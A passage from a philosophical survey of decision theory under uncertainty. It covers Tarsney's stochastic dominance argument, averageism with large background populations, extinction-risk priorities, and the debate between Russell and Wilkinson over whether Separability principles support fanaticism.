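Two other assumptions matter more than the exact choice of curve. One is that the background total has no lower bound. If we were certain that it couldn't be negative, the safe option would guarantee a world total of at least 1 and the gamble wouldn't, so the gamble couldn't dominate. Tarsney's argument requires that the universe could contain any amount of net suffering, which is hard to rule out given how little anyone knows about life elsewhere.

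Independence is easier to question. Suppose most of the 10^52 future lives would be digital, and we doubt that digital minds can have welfare. If they can't, the long shot has no value, and any digital civilisations elsewhere add nothing to the background. The long shot is therefore worthless in the cases where the background is narrowest and the safe option has its greatest advantage. Such doubts could raise the threshold well above its level for an independent background.

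The area argument also assumes that the options have finite expected values. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of humanity's future is undefined under probabilities that our evidence plausibly supports. In that case, the options may have no expected-value ranking for dominance to recover, though dominance can still rank some of them.

### Why should distant uncertainty matter?

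Tarsney admits that it sounds strange for our duties in a life-or-death case to depend on what we believe about beings in distant galaxies. His defence begins with Methuselah, the only being who ever exists, who will make only one choice. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is rational.

Methuselah now also has a box that will give him a random number of extra years, happy or unhappy. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. This distribution has even heavier tails than a Laplace distribution. Unhappy years cancel happy ones. Without the box, Methuselah could justify the safe choice because it guaranteed at least 100 happy years. With the box, the safe choice gives him a 50% chance of that, and the gamble gives him a 50.2% chance. The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching any other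 total, so he no longer has that reason for playing safe.

A utilitarian who is equally uncertain about welfare in the universe faces the same probabilities over the same totals, with the years spread among different beings. If the box matters to Methuselah, distant welfare should matter to the utilitarian. This argument is convincing for someone who cares only about the total, but less so for someone who thinks our reasons come from the particular people we could help, because distant strangers don't affect how likely a rescue here is to succeed.

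The dependence also differs from averageism's in that only our uncertainty about background welfare matters. Adding a known amount of welfare to the background moves both curves by the same distance, so the comparison between them stays the same. Good news about the Egyptians therefore makes no difference unless it also makes the total easier to predict.

### Averageism in a large world

A large background also changes averageism, and here the effect needs no uncertainty. Suppose N people exist whatever we do, with average welfare a, and we can add k people with total welfare W. The average rises by

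(W − ka)/(N + k).

If N is huge compared with every group we could add, the denominator is almost the same for each option. Averageism then ranks the options almost exactly by W − ka, which is how a critical-level view ranks them when the critical level is a. Tarsney and Thomas prove this convergence.

In one of their cases, ten billion people have welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2, or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, averageism favours raising the living to 2, however many people we could create. But suppose there are also 10 trillion background lives at an average of 0, and we could create 100 billion people. Raising the living then gives an average of about 0.002, and creating the new people gives about 0.016.

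Tarsney and Thomas think real backgrounds are at least this large. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, assuming that 10^11 are alive at a time and a tenth of them die each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20. If simpler animals get less weight, in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the mammal figure falls to about 10^13, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

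Aliens could add far more. The universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas treat the existence of alien civilisations as speculative and are much more confident in the animal estimates.

An averageist could exclude all these lives by counting only those in our causal future, the region our actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who both follow this rule can end up with an outcome that both think is worse than another they could have reached together. The first chooses whether to create someone at welfare 0 who will die before the second acts, or someone at −1 who will still be alive then. The second chooses whether to add three people at 5 or one at 6. If the person at 0 has already died, the second will add the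 one at 6, since that gives an average of 6 instead of 5. If the person at −1 is alive, the second will add the three at 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Foreseeing this, the first creates the person at −1, because creating the person at 0 would lead to an average of 3 instead of 3.5. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

A large background population also removes much of averageism's appeal. If 10^20 background lives have an average welfare of 0, averageism implies that adding 10^13 people at welfare 1 is better than adding 10^10 people at welfare 100. That is close to the Repugnant Conclusion, which averageism was supposed to avoid. If the background average is 10 instead, averageism implies that adding one person at −50 is better than adding ten people at 1, because the added people's total welfare minus their number times the background average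 (W − ka) is −60 in the first case and −90 in the second.

The rank-based view with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on does even worse. Suppose we can add either two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. If no one else exists, the second pair is better. If there were also ten Egyptians at 100, the first pair is better, because the person at 1,000 is now twelfth from the bottom and gets almost no weight.

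### The priority of preventing extinction

Tarsney's result gives totalists who are wary of gambling a reason to support some efforts to prevent human extinction. On the conservative estimate of background uncertainty, a project dominates saving one life for certain if it raises the chance of an enormous future by well over one in a billion. On the same estimate, it would have to raise that chance by roughly one in a million to dominate saving 1,000 lives for certain. Dominance therefore doesn't favour every small reduction in extinction risk over every ordinary charity, although wider uncertainty would lower these thresholds.

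For averageists, Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much the present generation should give up to make extinction less likely. They assume ten billion people alive now at welfare 1, a 50% chance of extinction, and a future population of 10^17 at welfare 2, which is roughly today's population sustained for a billion years. The background average is 0. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in the probability of extinction, their results imply the following sacrifices in average welfare:

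| Background lives | Averageism | Critical-level view, level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 | 0.02 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 10^20 background lives, averageists should give up 2% of the present generation's welfare for this tiny reduction in risk, just as the critical-level view requires. With 10^13, the sacrifice is much smaller, but still 2,000 times what it would be with no background lives. But if the future held Bostrom's 10^52 lives, 10^20 background lives would be far too few for the two views to agree fully.

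The direction of the effect depends on how well the background lives go. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if most of these lives belong to small animals that die young, average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. On averageism, humanity's survival would then look very valuable. But if the background consists mainly of flourishing alien civilisations with an average welfare of 3, a future population of 10^17 at welfare 2 would lower the average, and averageism would imply that it would be better if that population never existed. The Egyptology objection applies here too, with much more at stake than one birth, because the value of humanity's survival would depend on the happiness of aliens we will never meet.

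An infinite universe complicates both results. If the total is infinite or undefined whatever we do, adding a finite amount may make no difference to it. Tarsney points out that dominance can still rank options if there is some chance that the world is finite. Suppose two options have the same chances of infinitely good and infinitely bad worlds, and a 10% chance of a finite world worth 10 under one option and 11 under the other. Their expected values are undefined, but the second option dominates. For averageism, the difficulty is that the average welfare of infinitely many lives can depend on the order in which we count them. Averageism may therefore have no definite critical level to adopt, so an infinite background may not make it agree exactly with a critical-level view.

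## Do the arguments from separability to fanaticism contradict themselves?

The simplest argument does. A natural principle behind the distant-galaxy argument implies fanaticism in a few lines of proof, but together with stochastic dominance it also implies a contradiction. The debate is now about whether a weaker principle can support fanaticism without the contradiction.

The principle is Separability for prospects: for any prospects X, Y and Z, X is better than Y if and only if X combined with Z is better than Y combined with Z. To combine two prospects, we add what they give in each state. Background Independence covers only backgrounds that we know for certain, while Separability also covers uncertain ones, including those that depend on the same events as X and Y. The examples below assume totalism, so we can add values across regions.

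### A short proof of fanaticism

Wilkinson derives fanaticism from Separability and stochastic dominance through a long chain of trades, which requires transitivity. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, gives a shorter proof without the chain. Suppose we can save one life for sure or take a 10% chance of saving 11. If the gamble would win, nobody lives in a certain distant galaxy. The other 90% of the probability is split equally between ten states, in which the galaxy contains 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 people.

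| | Gamble wins (10%) | Ten other states (9% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant lives | 0 | 1, 2, ..., 10 |
| One life for sure, plus distant lives | 1 | 2, 3, ..., 11 |
| Gamble, plus distant lives | 11 | 1, 2, ..., 10 |

Both options guarantee a total of at least 1. For every total from 2 to 11, the gamble is one percentage point more likely to reach it, so the gamble dominates. By separability, the gamble is still better when we remove the distant lives. For a smaller probability, we use more states and a bigger prize. The prize never has to be much more than one life divided by the probability, so the proof comes close to establishing expected value theory.

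### The contradiction

Russell's counterexample adapts a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics in 2021. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble whose payoff in happy lives depends on when a coin first lands heads. We also flip a separate bonus coin, which affects two other gambles, X and Y, but not W. Each column of the table gives the bonus coin's result and the flip on which the main coin first lands heads.

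| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. These are W's payoffs with one life taken off each, so W dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason. If we start with two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, then by Separability, replacing the first with X makes things worse, and replacing the second with Y makes them worse again. But X + Y gives the same number of lives as W + W in every state, so W + W would have to be worse than itself.

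This can't happen if the expected values are finite. W's expected value would then be higher than both X's and Y's, so X and Y couldn't add up to two copies of W. But W's expected value is infinite, so subtracting one life from every payoff doesn't lower it.

Seidenfeld and colleagues concluded that two prospects can differ in value even if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Russell finds this untenable, because it would then matter morally which coins we flip. Wilkinson notes that regret theory satisfies Separability but violates both stochastic dominance and transitivity. Most people would rather give up Separability.

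Beckstead and Thomas could accept this, since they object only to dramatic violations of Separability. We could also restrict the principle to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, as Kosonen does. The short proof of fanaticism would still work and the contradiction would disappear. But Russell asks what could justify the restriction. If distant events are irrelevant because we can't affect them, they should be irrelevant however many possible outcomes they had. Wilkinson adds that this principle would still let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. The restricted principle also wouldn't apply to most real uncertainty about the past, which covers infinitely many possible amounts of value.

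I think Russell's challenge is fair but not decisive. Many rules that hold for finite sums fail for infinite ones, and we don't usually reject them for finite sums as a result. Even so, someone who relies on the restricted principle needs a better reason for the restriction than that it avoids the contradiction.

### Separability without fanaticism

We can also keep Separability in full and give up the assumption that only the total number of happy lives matters. Russell describes a model in which nearby lives and distant lives each have their own bounded utility function. We add the two utilities and maximise the expected sum. Distant lives then don't affect how we rank nearby prospects, even if nearby and distant outcomes are correlated. The model isn't fanatical, because total utility is bounded. It also gives the intuitive answer in the distant-galaxy case, because distant lives no longer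 reduce the utility that nearby lives can add.

The drawback is that moving people between regions changes how good the world is. Suppose each region's utility is x/(x+100), where x is the number of people there. Putting 100 people in one region gives a utility of 0.5, while splitting them evenly between two regions gives a total of 0.67. If 1,000 people live nearby and 10,000 far away, losing everyone nearby lowers total utility by 0.91, and no number of extra distant people could raise it by more than 0.01. The view also depends on where the boundary between regions is drawn. If Egypt and the present belong to the same region, the Egyptology objection returns, because the number of Egyptians affects how much people today can add to that region's utility.

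Russell proves that Separability and stochastic dominance rule out fanaticism in general, not just in this model, given two modest assumptions: that each region can contain goods as great as any in the other, and that for any two goods in a region, some good there is at least as good as both. The proof starts with any combination of a near good and a far good. If fanaticism is true, a half chance of some greater combination is better than the original one for sure. Separability and dominance let us split this greater combination, so that heads brings its near part and tails brings its far part. We can then find a single near good at least as good as either part. Having that near good for sure is at least as good as the original combination, so near goods can always make up for far ones. This lets us construct another contradiction like the one with W, X and Y.

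### The Indus Valley

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* had already given a different argument for fanaticism, in which the background is independent of the choice. This argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age contemporary of ancient Egypt about which we know much less.

Suppose someone uses tail discounting, ignoring the best and worst 2% of outcomes, and can either add 1 unit of welfare for sure or take a 1% chance of adding 1,000. If they know how much welfare there was in the Indus Valley, the 1% chance falls within the ignored 2%, so tail discounting ranks the sure unit higher. But if their uncertainty about the Indus Valley follows a Laplace distribution with scale 100, as in the worked case for Tarsney's theorem, the gamble dominates and tail discounting ranks it higher too.

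So this person should take the gamble, while knowing that any discovery about the Indus Valley would make the sure unit the better choice. They could spend years digging and reach a conclusion they could have predicted from the start. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational, and even more absurd than what the Egyptology objection describes.

Russell identifies the principle behind this reaction as Negative Reflection: if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y now. But fanatics violate it too. Suppose X and Y are independent St Petersburg gambles, Y pays one extra life in every case, and a fanatical theory ranks each gamble above any of its possible payoffs. Y is better than X because it dominates X. But Y can only pay a finite number of lives, and once we learn that number, the unplayed X is better. So we should choose Y, knowing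 that we would wish we had X whatever Y paid. Kosonen's money pump exploits the same pattern.

Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance therefore rule out fanaticism, so the Indology argument can't use both to support it. A smaller problem is that they also rule out outcomes that we can't compare. Suppose that neither a wilderness hike nor a moving play is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker improves the hike but doesn't make it better than the play. Option A gives the hike and the sticker if a fair coin lands heads, and the play if it lands tails. Option B gives the play if heads and the hike if tails. Both options give the same chance of the play, but A adds a sticker to the hike, so A stochastically dominates B. Yet A isn't better than B given either heads or tails, so Negative Reflection implies that A isn't better overall.

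Russell also considers a version of reflection for "at least as good", which allows for such cases but still rules out fanaticism. It has some appeal, since it is hard to see how a policy of taking a gamble only if further research showed it to be at least as good as the alternative could be worse than refusing the gamble. Russell reports that, together with other standard axioms, this version of reflection leads to expected utility theory with bounded utility. If we apply bounded utility to the total, some findings about the Indus Valley could favour the gamble and others the sure unit, so the research could help us choose. But the ranking would then depend on how well people lived there, which is the original Egyptology objection.

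### Separability for independent backgrounds

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that full Separability is false and proposes a weaker principle that applies only if the background is probabilistically independent of both options, meaning that learning how an option turned out would give us no information about the background. What happened in ancient Egypt is normally independent of our choices in this way.

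The weaker principle still supports fanaticism. For any long shot with a high enough prize, some independent, heavy-tailed background makes it dominate the sure good. The principle then implies that the long shot is also better without the background.

Russell's contradiction no longer follows. Its first step adds W to both W and X, and W is not independent of itself. Its second step adds X to both W and Y, and the same coins determine all three. If we used separate coins in the distant galaxy, X and Y would no longer add up to W + W in every state, because a large payoff from one could coincide with either a large or a small payoff from the other.

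Wilkinson also wants a reason for the restriction that doesn't depend on its avoiding the contradiction. The proposed reason is the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. Suppose we can divide the possibilities into events so that, given each event, we face the same pair of prospects, except that every payoff in both has shifted by the same amount. If the first prospect is at least as good as the second given every event, it is at least as good overall, and if it is better given every event, it is better overall. When the background value is independent of the gamble, we can divide the possibilities this way by how much value there was in ancient Egypt. We can't do this when the background is correlated with the gamble, because learning about the background also changes the gamble's odds.

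The principle doesn't apply to the two independent St Petersburg gambles, because the first gamble's outcome changes only one side of the comparison. If the first gamble pays 2, we compare 2 with the second gamble, and if it pays 4, we compare 4 with the second gamble.

This support for the repair has a gap. The Same-But-Shifted principle and Background Independence let us infer a ranking with the background from the same ranking without it. The argument for fanaticism needs the reverse inference. That inference works if every pair of prospects has a ranking, but Wilkinson doesn't assume this. On Tarsney's view, one option is better than another only if it stochastically dominates it. This view satisfies stochastic dominance, Background Independence and the Same-But-Shifted principle, but it isn't fanatical, because it leaves the long shot and the sure good unranked when we know the background.

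### Is the repair consistent?

Wilkinson says the repaired principle seems compatible with stochastic dominance and fanaticism, but doesn't prove it. We can construct a proof from a theorem in economics. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) show in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if X has a higher expected value than Y, and both expected values are finite, then there is some Z, independent of both, that makes X + Z stochastically dominate Y + Z.

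Let us therefore call X better than Y whenever some independent Z has this effect. The resulting ranking has every property we need:

- It respects stochastic dominance, because if X already dominates Y, we can let Z be zero.
- It is transitive. If one background makes X dominate Y and another makes Y dominate V, the sum of independent copies of both makes X dominate V.
- It never ranks a prospect above itself, since nothing dominates itself.
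- It is fanatical, because we can always raise a long shot's prize until its expected value exceeds that of the sure good.
- It satisfies the repaired principle. If X is better than Y with an independent background B, then B and Z together form a background that makes X better without B. In the other direction, adding B to both sides preserves dominance.

The ranking leaves many pairs with equal or infinite expected values unranked, but an incomplete ranking is enough to show that the principles don't contradict one another.

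### Why a risk-averse person can refuse

The repaired principle is consistent but may still be false, and many people will reject one of its consequences. Wilkinson acknowledges that it implies almost complete risk neutrality, because whenever one prospect has a higher expected value than another, some background will make it dominant. For example, we would have to prefer a coin flip that either loses 100 lives or saves 101 over doing nothing. Pomatto and colleagues show that, for gambles without extremely heavy tails, expected value is the only measure that respects dominance, adds across independent gambles and gives a sure payoff of 1 the value 1.

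Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes a case in which 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while another saves 400 for certain. Many people would choose the second, and Zhao grants that this seems permissible, but under the repaired principle the first is better.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits saving 400 people for certain rather than taking a 1/2 chance of saving 1,000. If we replace each probability p with p^2, the gamble is worth 250 lives and the safe option 400. Now suppose that 0, 1,000 or 2,000 people will survive an unrelated disaster far away, with equal probability. If we gamble, the chances of at least 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 survivors in total are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. Squaring each chance, multiplying by 1,000 and adding the results gives a value of 972. The safe option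 guarantees 400 survivors, with a 2/3 chance of at least 1,000 more and a 1/3 chance of 2,000 more. Squaring these chances in the same way gives a value of 956. So the gamble is better, although the safe option would be better if we knew the number of distant survivors, whatever it was. This is the Indology problem with only three possible backgrounds.

A risk-averse person has a reasonable answer. The gamble carries a 1/2 chance that nobody survives without the distant disaster, but only a 1/6 chance with it. Learning the number of distant survivors removes one source of uncertainty, so the gamble then accounts for all the remaining risk. This difference is relevant to someone who cares about risk to the total, and accepting the Same-But-Shifted principle means assuming that it isn't.

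Risk-averse theorists also have other reasons to reject principles of this kind. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) discusses how the theory handles the Allais preferences. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. We can set up the two choices so that they differ only in the amount that both options pay if an 89% event occurs. If that shared payoff can change which option is better, it is less surprising that a shared background can.

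Zhao argues against risk aversion by considering long series of decisions. If we faced 100 independent cases like the disease, always choosing the gamble would have a 97.2% chance of saving more people than always playing safe. Zhao concludes that we should choose on each occasion as we would want to choose throughout the series. This argument gives little support to fanaticism, because if each gamble had a 1 in 10^30 chance of winning, even a series containing every decision humans have ever made would almost certainly not include a win.

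Rejecting the repaired principle doesn't refute fanaticism either. Buchak's theory can be fanatical, so a risk-averse person may reject this argument and still have to accept its conclusion.

### Fanaticism about bad outcomes

Russell gives another argument from Background Independence that doesn't need heavy tails. It uses a finite version of the Sure Thing Principle: if two prospects are equally good given that some event doesn't happen, then whichever is better given that it does happen is better overall. With a few further assumptions, this leads to fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

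Russell illustrates the result with the utility function −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives. This function rescales the exponential function discussed earlier, so it satisfies Background Independence and isn't fanatical about good lives. One happy life for sure has a utility of −0.5, while a coin flip between none and two has an expected utility of −0.625. If the sure option is better, Background Independence implies that it remains better when we subtract any fixed amount from every payoff, so the curve must keep bending downwards as totals become negative. Ten bad lives for sure have a utility of −1,024, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of twenty has an expected utility of about −1,050, so the small chance is worse.

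One of the further assumptions is that a coin flip between a good outcome and a bad one is always better than doing nothing, worse than doing nothing or exactly as good. Tarsney's dominance theory doesn't rank such coin flips against doing nothing, so it can satisfy the other assumptions without either kind of fanaticism. But it therefore also leaves open whether to risk one death for an even chance of saving a million people.
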